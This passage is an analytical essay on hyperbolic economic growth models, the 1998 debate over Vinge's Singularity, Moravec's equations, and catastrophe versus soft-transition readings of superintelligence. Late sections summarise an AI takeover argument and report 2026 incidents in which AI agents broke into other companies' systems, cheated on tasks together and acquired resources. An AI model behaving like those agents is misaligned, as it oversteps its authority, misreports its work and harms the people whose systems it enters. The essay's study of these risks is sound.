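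On a hyperbola, the time left before the blow-up equals one divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With a B of 0.55, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 would require output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate. Roodman reports the same problem in statistical terms. Most of the recorded figures fall close to the middle of the range that the model predicts for them, but from 1960 onwards each one falls lower in its range than the last, a run that independent shocks should not produce.

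Roodman does not believe in infinite output either. He notes that the equation leaves out that real investment does not happen in infinitely small, instant steps, that people would change how much they save if growth became extreme, and that production uses up natural resources. In one of his simulations, output takes off, exhausts the resources it depends on, and falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

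### What the early figures can support

All these estimates rely on figures for periods when nobody collected data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence of a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that a one-off rise in growth around that time fits the data at least as well.

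An error in the population estimate for the year 1 alone can turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. Kremer's series has 170 million people in that year and 425 million in 1500, so population growth rises from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth would fall from 0.042% to 0.034%. One of the alternative series that Kremer reprints has 300 million for that year. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues, whose database Roodman uses to weight his observations, put the uncertainty for the year 1 at plus or minus 75%.

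Population figures for earlier periods are less reliable. For the time before 500,000 BC, Hanson used an estimate of half a million people from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the article's figures for land area and density and got 9.65 million. Weiss readily accepted that there was probably a mistake.

No one has records of world output in 5000 BC, so the early figures in both output series are derived mostly from population estimates. As Roodman explains, DeLong converted older population estimates into incomes using the relationship between population growth and income in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman set income at $400 a person in 10,000 BC and filled most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Early agreement between the two curves is therefore not independent evidence.

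Roodman did test for errors by shifting all the figures down, by a large factor for ancient times and a tiny one for modern times. This moved the median blow-up year only from 2047 to 2050, and shifting the figures up moved it to 2043. But the test moves every ancient figure in the same direction, which preserves most of the pattern. It doesn't cover a case where the figure for the year 1 is wrong and the one for 10,000 BC is right.

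In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures from the year 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. But he argued that the remaining evidence, the obvious speed-up over the whole of history and the well-recorded one since 1500, fits continuous acceleration. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters, so he thought it should have to fit clearly better to be preferred. He also thought it fits the period after 1500 badly, because growth then rose steadily instead of jumping once.

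This is a strong point against three clean exponentials, but a weaker one against the alternative Garfinkel found most likely, in which growth before each transition was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling. A gradual transition lasting three centuries, as in Hanson's preferred version, would also produce a steady rise after 1500.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel with a different objection, that he had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output. That means a B of exactly 1, but any B above zero leads to infinity, so the data could reject Kremer's exponent without rejecting a blow-up. Roodman was still open to the idea that growth came in bursts. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Deciding between bursts and a smooth curve with noise would require an equally explicit random model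 of the bursts, and he knew of none.

Roodman also argued that giving his model even a little weight should change a forecast greatly. If a conventional forecast gets 99% of the weight and his model gets 1%, expected output is still infinite, because 1% of infinity is infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the curve's rise to infinity, which everyone agrees must be wrong. If output has a finite ceiling, expected output depends on how high that ceiling is, and the historical data contain no information about that.

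### Why the acceleration stopped

The dispute about ancient figures does not affect the best-measured period. According to a comment in *Hyperbolic growth*, world output grew by about 6% in 1965 and by about 3.5% a year after it had doubled three more times. With Roodman's exponent, the growth rate should have roughly tripled over those doublings. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, a plain-language account of his model, Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, so nobody can be sure that this one is different. He is right that nobody can be sure, but the same is true of any trend that has stopped.

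Kremer had given a better answer in 1993 by explaining why growth slowed. His simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to new technology, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. As technology improves faster and faster, population eventually cannot keep up, and incomes rise above subsistence. When incomes are low, a rise leads to more surviving children. When they are high, a rise leads parents to have fewer children, because their time is worth more and education costs more. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines, even without any shortages.

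If φ is 1, the growth rate of technology rises for as long as population does, and income growth should keep accelerating, which did not happen in the leading economies. If φ is below 1, the steady growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of population, because only a growing number of inventors can offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once population levels off, technology still advances, but more and more slowly.

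In a report on whether growth could exceed 30% a year before 2100, Open Philanthropy explains this in terms of inputs. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more labour, capital and technology, which together raised output more than proportionally. The demographic transition of the late nineteenth century cut the link from output to labour. Capital and technology alone did not raise output more than proportionally, and growth stopped accelerating.

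If this is right, growth stopped following the hyperbola because extra output no longer produced more researchers. Anything that turned output back into researchers, such as machines that could do research, might restore the hyperbola. A reader commenting on *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people would no longer be the limit. Faster growth could return even if research keeps getting harder. Roodman calculates that an economy which reinvests in all its inputs except natural resources either takes off or decays rather than settling at a stable level, even if ideas become harder to find much faster than American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest.

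This argument makes the historical curve less important than it first appears. It depends on the theory of nonrival ideas and on whether machines can really replace researchers. Someone who accepts both could expect another acceleration even if growth before 1700 was irregular, and a good fit to the year 1000 is not evidence that machines can do researchers' work.

### The estimates since 2025

New work has mostly strengthened the case that the pattern of growth has changed. Yakovenko found in 2025 that population began to follow its hyperbolic curve only around 1700, which is closer to Garfinkel's single transition than to Kremer's unbroken trend. Roodman's paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but its text and estimates date from June 2020.

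Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, question even exponential growth. Across countries and periods, they find that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. Professional forecasts follow the same pattern.

Additive growth today does not rule out hyperbolic growth in the past. If φ is 0, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount to technology every year, the pattern Jones and colleagues describe, and the growth rate slowly declines. But if better technology also means more people, the same research equation makes population grow with an exponent of 5/3 and blow up. The actual number of researchers has risen a great deal, so φ would now have to be below 0, but a moderately negative value would not prevent the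 blow-up.

Nobody in the dispute denies that growth is far faster now than it was ten thousand years ago. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still says the record fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, though the evidence is ambiguous. Better archaeology might narrow the uncertainty about the centuries before 1500, but the blow-up dates are easier to check. If output were going to become infinite in 2047 with Roodman's exponent, the world economy should now be growing by about 9% a year, but it is growing by roughly 3%.

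## What Vinge meant by "singularity": the exchanges of 1997 to 2003

The economists' hyperbolas become infinite on calculable dates. Vinge had no such curve, but the word "singularity" suggested one. Sandberg notes that some readers thought a technological singularity involved a mathematical one, and so dismissed the idea as physically impossible.

The philosopher Max More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, quotes Vinge as saying in 1997 that "singularity" was "not meant to imply that some variable blows up to infinity". Vinge meant that creatures smarter than people would drive events, and that progress would become unknowable in a new way. He said that someone with a time machine could bring Mark Twain to 1997 and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but that a goldfish would stay "permanently clueless" however long one tried to explain it.

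*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, from the following year, is a fuller record. Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself, and Vinge answered each of them. Hanson had also invited Good, Moravec and DeLong, but they did not comment. The argument continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

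### The infinity that Vinge did not mean

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argued that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that such terms always exist because nothing works perfectly. In his view, breakdowns and failures of power or support would interrupt any small group that tried to race ahead of everyone else.

As mathematics, this is true only of some kinds of resistance. The equation dx/dt = 0.05x², starting from 1, becomes infinite at year 20. If friction takes away 2% of x every year, the equation becomes

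dx/dt = 0.05x² − 0.02x

and still blows up, after 25.5 years. The friction grows in proportion to x, while the growth term increases with its square. Resistance removes the infinity only if it eventually keeps pace with the x² term. On the mailing list, the physicist Michael Nielsen objected that Benford's interruptions might also be temporary. In the equation, a pause of three years just moves the blow-up three years later.

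In his replies to Benford, Vinge agreed that his version of a singularity did not imply an infinity. He said it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took, since some apparently immovable barriers might be misconceptions. He disagreed only about whether superhuman minds would keep depending on ordinary people for their physical needs. He expected them to have their own infrastructure soon.

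Another commentator, Peter McCluskey, wanted to replace the word "singularity". He thought its mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect an instant jump, when they should expect a steep curve that levels off. He proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge replied that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity". He liked "the transcendence" but worried that it sounded religious.

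The word "singularity" had attracted Vinge because general relativity and mathematical modelling use it for "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. This is a much milder idea than an unknowable future, because a better model may replace the one that failed, as quantum mechanics replaced earlier models of the atom.

### Three claims under one word

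The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three different ideas in what people called the singularity. His comment is one of eight from the debate that *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) reprints. He named the ideas as follows:

- Verticality: a time when technology develops extremely fast
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence
- Unpredictability: a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics

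Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. He asked whether it would be a singularity if superhuman machines arrived and technology advanced rapidly, but people could still predict the results. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but wanted an answer so that people would not talk past each other.

In his answer, Vinge dropped verticality from the definition. He expected it by analogy with past progress, but called it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines atom by atom, would not cause a singularity without superintelligence, because he thought the designs would become so complex that progress would level off.

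Verticality does not require a blow-up in any case, since an economy that doubled every month would already count as vertical.

In a message of 16 September, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, neither of them about a growth rate. The first was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress. The second was that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

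Hanson had hoped for a theory specific enough to test, and gave up the same day. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast they would come were not part of the concept. The complaint was fair, because the narrower position is easier to defend but economic data can neither support nor refute it.

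### Why each improvement might be harder than the last

In his own comment, Hanson had tested the claim about speed, which he paraphrased as "Smarter entities reproduce even smarter entities faster." He wrote that some people imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. They assume that a smarter engineer works faster and that the task stays equally hard.

Suppose the first improvement takes a week, and each improvement makes the engineer 1% faster, so the next one takes slightly less time. An infinite number of improvements then takes 101 weeks in total.

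Hanson rejected the assumption that each improvement takes the same amount of work, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Under that assumption, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within two years. If each improvement takes 1% more work than the one before, growth is only exponential, as in Solomonoff's model when rising difficulty offsets faster machines, and after ten years the engineer is 177 times as intelligent as at the start. If each takes 2% more work, the improvements come more and more slowly, and the engineer is only about six times as intelligent after ten years.

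Hanson gave several examples of improvement that slows down or stays steady. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose during the twentieth century without accelerating. These examples are weak evidence about machines that redesign themselves, because students and factory workers do not redesign their own brains.

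His example from chip design is better, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. Their tools made them far more capable, but their design tasks had also become harder, so Moore's law did not speed up. This resembles the exponential case.

Hanson also doubted that faster minds mean faster economic growth. If smarter or quicker thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, output jumps once but does not have to grow faster afterwards.

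During the open discussion, Hanson argued that timing was now the central issue. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world at some point in the next billion years, but Vinge expected such minds within a few decades and the transformation a few years later. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become much faster in the twentieth century with little effect on the pace of progress.

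The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might still be doing too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference. This did not satisfy Hanson, who said that even if total computing power set the pace and kept growing at its current rate, the result might be a doubling every two years, perhaps too slow for what Vinge described.

### How far Vinge gave way on "unknowable"

The commentators objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson thought the comparison with goldfish was misleading because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People have general language and a developing science of mind, so they should be able to understand much about minds more capable than their own. They can also work in groups, which already manage systems too complex for any one member to understand.

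Bostrom objected that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to try for a good outcome, since they could not foresee the effects of their actions. He thought some predictions were reasonable, for example that economic logic should explain part of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. His objection was a problem for Vinge, who had hoped in 1993 that people could influence how the Singularity began.

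Nielsen pointed out that a forecaster needs only reasons to think some futures more likely than others, not certainty. The limits set by physics and computation provide a few such reasons. For example, computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can solve certain problems, whoever attempts them. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even a superhuman mind could not reach.

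Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only an intuition. He still leaned towards the strong version of his claim, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, people are conscious of only a small part of what happens in their own minds, and the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might likewise be no greater than a human intellect, even if it drew on far more powerful unconscious processes. People can fairly easily imagine such a creature, because it would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

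Vinge still held the "mild form" of the claim, that progress after the Singularity would be different in kind from past progress and harder to know about. Hanson said Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked to use the word.

In the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that a singularity defined by the limits of prediction is relative to the observer. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction, the singularity would not occur for him, however fast everything was changing.

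In a message of 19 September 1998, Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be a better word for the event for people who became greater than human. In 1983 he had compared the event to the centre of a black hole. The horizon is the outer boundary, which a falling traveller crosses without noticing.

Vinge preferred "singularity" to "horizon" for two reasons. He expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, too large for ordinary human flexibility to absorb. He also thought "horizon" implied that the same person exists on both sides. An embryo grows into a child, but Vinge thought that change too great to describe as the embryo reaching a new horizon.

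### Moravec's equations

A few months after Vinge had told his critics that nothing becomes infinite, Moravec published the conditions under which something would. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses two quantities. W is the world's knowledge, and V is the speed and memory of computers. He assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, and chooses the units to avoid constants:

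V = e^W

If people do all the research at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1, so knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.

If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their power, then dW/dt = V. Since the proportional growth rate of V is dW/dt, dV/dt = V². This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, as in the 1960 population equation. If t is measured from the blow-up, so that earlier dates are negative, the solution is V = −1/t.

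Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people continuing at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Suppose that people working alone would double computing power every two years. The equation then gives the following course:

| Time before the blow-up | Computers' research, compared with people's | The same, if people alone had improved computers |
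|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 4 years | 33% | 25% |
| 2 years | 100% | 50% |
| 1 year | 241% | 71% |
| 1 month | 3,400% | 97% |
| 0 | Infinite | 100% |

In the mixed equation, computers do as much research as people exactly one doubling time, or two years, before the equation reaches infinity. A forecaster who extended the ordinary Moore's law curve would expect computers to match people on the date the mixed equation reaches infinity.

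The table also helps address Hanson's point about fast computers and slow progress. Ten years before the end, computers are still doing only 3% as much research as people, so their speed has hardly affected the total. As Finney had suspected, the modest effect of computers by 1998 was therefore not evidence against this equation, though it didn't support it either.

Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic. He had been thinking of independent inventions, such as a better sorting method, a simpler chip design and a new type of circuit, each of which multiplies the benefit of the others. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power.

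The infinity was surprisingly hard to remove. If computers do all the work and computing power V depends on knowledge W as V = e^W, then W starts at zero and reaches infinity after one unit of time. Replacing W in the exponent with its square root delays the infinity to two units, and using its fourth root delays it to 24. Moravec got ordinary exponential growth only when he made computing power proportional to knowledge, V = W.

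He next supposed that the number of computers and the power of each both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power V is then W², and with people still contributing, dW/dt = W² + 1. The solution is W = tan(t), which first becomes infinite at t = π/2. The threshold for a blow-up therefore lay somewhere between V = W and V = W², a range in which Moravec had expected no blow-up.

Kurzweil's website published an exchange about these equations in 2001, "Singularity Math Trialogue", under the names of Moravec, Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Two years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the cases in between. He wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n+1)/n:

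dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

If x starts at 1, the solution is

x = (n/(n − t))^n

and x becomes infinite at t = n. With n = 100, for example, the exponent is 1.01 and the blow-up comes at t = 100. As n increases, Moravec writes, the singularity recedes further into the future "but never actually goes away".

### Kurzweil's double exponential

There is still room between exponential growth and all of these powers. Moravec found an equation there that grows extremely fast without a blow-up:

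dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

x = e^(e^t − 1)

This is a double exponential. Starting from 1, x reaches 5.6 at t = 1, 595 at t = 2 and 194 million at t = 3, but it is finite on every date.

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" describes the same kind of growth in words. As Sandberg summarises it, progress is exponential because each stage of technology helps people build the next. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If the growth rate is e^t, x follows Moravec's double exponential exactly.

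The disagreement between an infinity and a double exponential can come down to how the budget grows. Suppose each computer's power is proportional to knowledge, and let N be the number of computers, so that

dW/dt = NW

Knowledge, W, follows a double exponential if the number of computers, N, grows exponentially regardless of W, but it becomes infinite in a finite time if N grows in proportion to W. Kurzweil expects resources to grow because better technology attracts them, which sounds closer to the second case. His reasoning gives a double exponential only if N rises as the logarithm of W. In either case, spending on computers could not outgrow the world economy for long.

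Moravec then showed that a small change brings the infinity back. Squaring the last factor, to give x(1 + log x)², makes x infinite at t = 1. Substituting y = 1 + log x shows why. In Kurzweil's case dy/dt = y, so y grows exponentially and is always finite. Squaring the factor gives dy/dt = y², so y and x both become infinite in a finite time. Any power above 1 has the same effect.

Moravec could also add further logarithms. Multiplying by 1 + log(1 + log x) gives a triple exponential, again without a blow-up, and the next factor gives a quadruple one. He wondered what would happen if the sequence never ended. The product would then have no finite value for any x above 1, because the added factors approach 1 too slowly.

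Past data cannot settle which type of curve is right. The growth rate in the hyperbolic equation is x^(1/n), which equals

1 + (log x)/n + (log x)²/(2n²) + ...

A double exponential can match the first two terms, and the remaining terms are small until x has grown enormously. If n = 20 and computing power at first doubles every two years, then after twenty years the hyperbola has risen about 4,970-fold and the double exponential about 3,960-fold. On the logarithmic graphs normally used for such data, the gap is less than 3% of the total rise, and a slightly different starting rate would close most of it. Yet in year 58 the hyperbola becomes infinite, while the double exponential has risen about 800-trillion-fold.

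Less precise data allow even greater disagreement. In *Models of Technological Singularity*, a chapter of the 2013 anthology, Sandberg describes how Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to a list of turning points in evolution and history and placed the present about halfway along the curve. Kurzweil replotted the same list and concluded that the rate of turning points was doubling every decade.

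### What the equations leave out

Finney, who had worked out similar equations himself, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns and effort wasted on coordinating more computers and people. Diminishing returns do not always remove the infinity. If V = e^W and research grows only with the square root of computing power, the blow-up still happens but takes twice as long.

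*Re: Hans Moravec*, a reply to Finney on the mailing list, called it a more serious problem that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The criticism was partly deserved, since Moravec's equations contain no investment, wages or prices.

But growth economists often excluded a blow-up from the start. Sandberg cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who studied the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a future date, and if φ is below 1, it started from nothing on a past date. They considered both impossible, which left only φ = 1 and exponential growth. Sandberg objects, much as Ord does, that a simplified model does not have to hold for all time.

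### A shared mechanism and a metaphor

Moravec put Vinge's name on his equations, and they share a mechanism with the 1993 essay, in which better minds or machines produce the next improvement sooner. But Vinge did not derive his Singularity from a growth equation. Moravec's equations leave it out, since they describe amounts of knowledge and computing power and have no term for a mind greater than human. In the mixed equation, computers match people's research two years before the blow-up, and the curve is smooth at that point.

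Greater-than-human intelligence could also arrive without a blow-up, even if machines improved at a constant rate. Sandberg, drawing on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that people might still experience steady progress as a sudden jump, because they notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it.

The other part of Vinge's idea, that human models will fail, is connected to the equations only by metaphor. Moravec's formula gives a definite value of x for every date before the blow-up, so a quantity can be perfectly predictable as it grows toward infinity.

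Prediction can also fail when nothing becomes infinite. Sandberg describes a model of prices by Kay Hammacher, in which supply and demand readjust each period. For some settings the model is chaotic, meaning that small errors in the starting figures grow exponentially until a forecast is useless, though every price stays finite. Vinge expected a different kind of unpredictability. People fully understand the rules of such a market, but he was concerned with minds whose reasoning people could not follow. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had an equation for such minds.

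## Catastrophe or transition: how the Singularity has been read since 1986

By the end of his exchange with Hanson and the other critics, Vinge had dropped both infinity and rapid growth from his definition. That left open what would happen to people, a question he had built a novel around in 1986.

### An empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime* is set fifty million years in the future. According to Kirkus Reviews, humanity vanished suddenly in the 23rd century. The few people left had been inside "bobbles", spherical force fields in which time stands still. They find a planet with rearranged continents and no trace of civilisation, and they disagree about what happened.

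The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 book on science fiction and transhumanism, lists the characters' theories about the disappearance, which include alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. One character rejects all of these. Before the disappearance, almost every measure of progress had been growing exponentially, and by 2200 people could increase human intelligence. The character finds it absurd to call what followed "the Extinction" and calls it a Singularity instead, because at that point "extrapolation breaks down" and people need new models to understand events.

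The *Introduction* takes this to mean that people could only have moved on to a higher form of existence. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* likewise compares the empty Earth to a playground that an evolving humanity has left behind. But if extrapolation breaks down in the 23rd century, it cannot show that people survived it. The survivors would find an empty planet whether everyone else had died or left.

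Part of the difficulty is that "the end" could refer to at least four things:

- human lives
- human control over events
- people's ability to predict what comes next
- a growth regime, meaning a long period in which growth follows one rule

In the novel, the last two have ended, because the old trends stopped and the survivors cannot work out what replaced them. The survivors are arguing about whether the first two ended as well, and the charts of past progress do not help them decide.

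Each of the four can also end while others continue. World population growth stopped being hyperbolic in the 1960s because families became smaller, which ended a growth regime without a disaster. People might hand over control to machines that treated them well while the economy kept growing at its old rate.

### The case for catastrophe

In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that the Singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He also thought people might destroy themselves by more ordinary means first, and feared that the 1990s would be a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. He thought such self-destruction would explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations, better than the Singularity would.

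Two years later, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in the magazine *Wired*. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) summarises his claim as being that the most powerful technologies of the 21st century threaten to make humans an endangered species. Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, whose products might be able to copy themselves. An engineered germ could do so without any intelligence, so the catastrophe Joy feared could happen even if the superhuman minds Vinge predicted were never created.

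Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of the catastrophe reading, argued in the 1998 exchange that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable. He reasoned that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. He later abandoned this argument because a mind can be very capable of reaching its goals whatever they are.

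Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot choose exactly what a system will end up wanting.
2. What a system wants may match its makers' wishes during training and diverge from them once it is far more capable.
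3. For almost any goal, the matter and energy that keep people alive would be useful, and people might get in the way.
4. A mind far better than people at science and strategy would win a conflict with them.
5. People would not get a second attempt.

The argument requires only one system that is far enough ahead, not infinite growth or a particular growth curve. The second and third steps matter most, because a system that cared even moderately about people might leave them enough to live on.

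*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had changed in the year between the book's publication and September 2026. Much of it concerns AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. These agents got onto the internet in May and began breaking into other companies' systems in July. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

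These events are good evidence for the first step, because nobody at OpenAI wanted this behaviour, but they are weaker evidence for the later steps. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out that the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down. He thought a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. Yudkowsky's argument does not require AI to set its own goals, because an AI could be just as dangerous while pursuing a goal it picked up from its training or instructions.

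Other researchers consider catastrophe less certain. Paul Christiano, who had defended the idea that economic growth accelerated continuously through history, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his position in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano wants to pause progress in the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, have caught up. His estimate depends on how fast developers choose to proceed, whereas in the finite-time growth models an equation fixes the date of the singularity in advance.

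### Hard and soft takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from human-level intelligence to intelligence far greater than human. A hard takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a soft takeoff lasts years or decades.

Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be "ever so much safer". The worst case he described in 1998 was a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two states each have a military programme to build a superintelligence, and each believes that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology until the race reaches "final hours where very big chances are taken". He doubted that even using nuclear weapons would slow technical progress much, but thought that this "might be a real extinction event".

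The danger here comes from haste as well as from the machines. Either government might have spent months testing its system if it had thought it had the time.

Max More argued in the same exchange that a takeoff would be soft, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but did not see why much greater intelligence should follow at once, since human researchers already have human-level minds and have not yet built better ones. More also thought that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

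More's first argument overlooks that nobody can copy a good human researcher a million times or run one at a hundred times normal speed. His second argument is stronger, but it applies to changes in the physical world. An AI with enough computers could design its successor without building a factory. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence has to gain people's cooperation, whereas the agents of 2026 broke into systems to use them.

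A "soft" takeoff can still be very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano suggested in 2018 that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, whereas at today's rate of roughly 3%, output takes about 23 years to double.

A soft takeoff is not necessarily safe either. It gives people more time to notice problems, but they have to use it. If each small step is profitable and does no visible harm, they may gradually give up control and find they cannot get it back. Christiano expects fairly smooth economic change but still gives even odds of disaster.

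*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about how fast AI will advance. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, since either probability is high enough to require a plan. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. This second dispute matters more to the outcome, and better estimates of speed would not resolve it.

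### Merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known account of a transition in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029, and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He expected tiny machines in the bloodstream to connect the brain to computers outside the body. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

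Kurzweil's double exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time, so it does not blow up on either date. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. A threshold of a million times would have put the date ten doublings earlier. His curve has no sudden break, although newspapers often describe one when they contrast his forecast with gentler ones.

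In Kurzweil's account, people merge with the machines and so do not lose control to them. This avoids a loss of human control only if the merged beings still count as the same people. Moravec had argued at Vision-21 that competition would eventually leave nothing human in such a mind. The two could agree on every physical event and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

Vinge tried out a hopeful version of his own in 1996, in a short essay for a British science-fiction convention. He thought people feared a post-human era because they remembered how humans had treated other animals, and he suggested bacteria and companies as better comparisons. Bacteria compete, but they also pass genes between very different types, so useful solutions are seldom lost. He described them as a library of 4 billion years of solutions. Companies go bankrupt, but few of their employees die, and what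 they know remains useful elsewhere. He suggested that superhuman minds with weak boundaries between them might compete in the same way, and the losers would continue to take part.

The comparison is about how such minds would treat one another. Ordinary people would be outside this arrangement because they have firm boundaries and cannot exchange parts of their minds. In one of Vinge's own examples, which is less comforting, oxygen poisoned the atmosphere nearly two billion years ago for the bacteria that could not tolerate it. They survive today in places that oxygen does not reach.

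In 1998 Vinge considered whether people and superhuman minds might want to live in different places. The most advanced minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that "second and third rate superhumans" might unfortunately still be stuck on Earth.

### The turning point

Andrey Korotayev, whose population model includes literacy, accepts that a blow-up date is meaningful but draws a much less alarming conclusion from it. In a 2018 article he examined two lists of major steps in the history of life and technology, one from Kurzweil and one from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The gaps between the steps shrink in a way that closely fits a hyperbola, which blows up in about 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for Panov's. Both dates are close to 2026.87, the date given by the 1960 population equation.

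Korotayev saw no reason to expect an enormous acceleration at that point. He thought it more likely to be an inflection point, after which the pace of change would gradually slow.

The agreement between the dates is less impressive than it looks. Sandberg warns that people remember more about recent events and find them more dramatic, so turning points will appear to crowd together near the present. Authors can also choose examples that fit, even without meaning to. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins derived a date of 2053 from only five "mindsteps" in human thought, using a formula in which each interval is a quarter as long as the one before. Any series of intervals that shrinks by a constant factor converges on some date, whether or not the pattern means anything.

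The idea of a slowdown has better support, because population growth has already slowed. But the blow-up date does not indicate when a slowdown will begin. The population growth rate began to fall in about 1962, some 64 years before the equation reached infinity. Other turning points may have passed too. D. J. LePoire fitted S-shaped curves to discoveries in physics and found that the field as a whole had passed its midpoint in about 1925.

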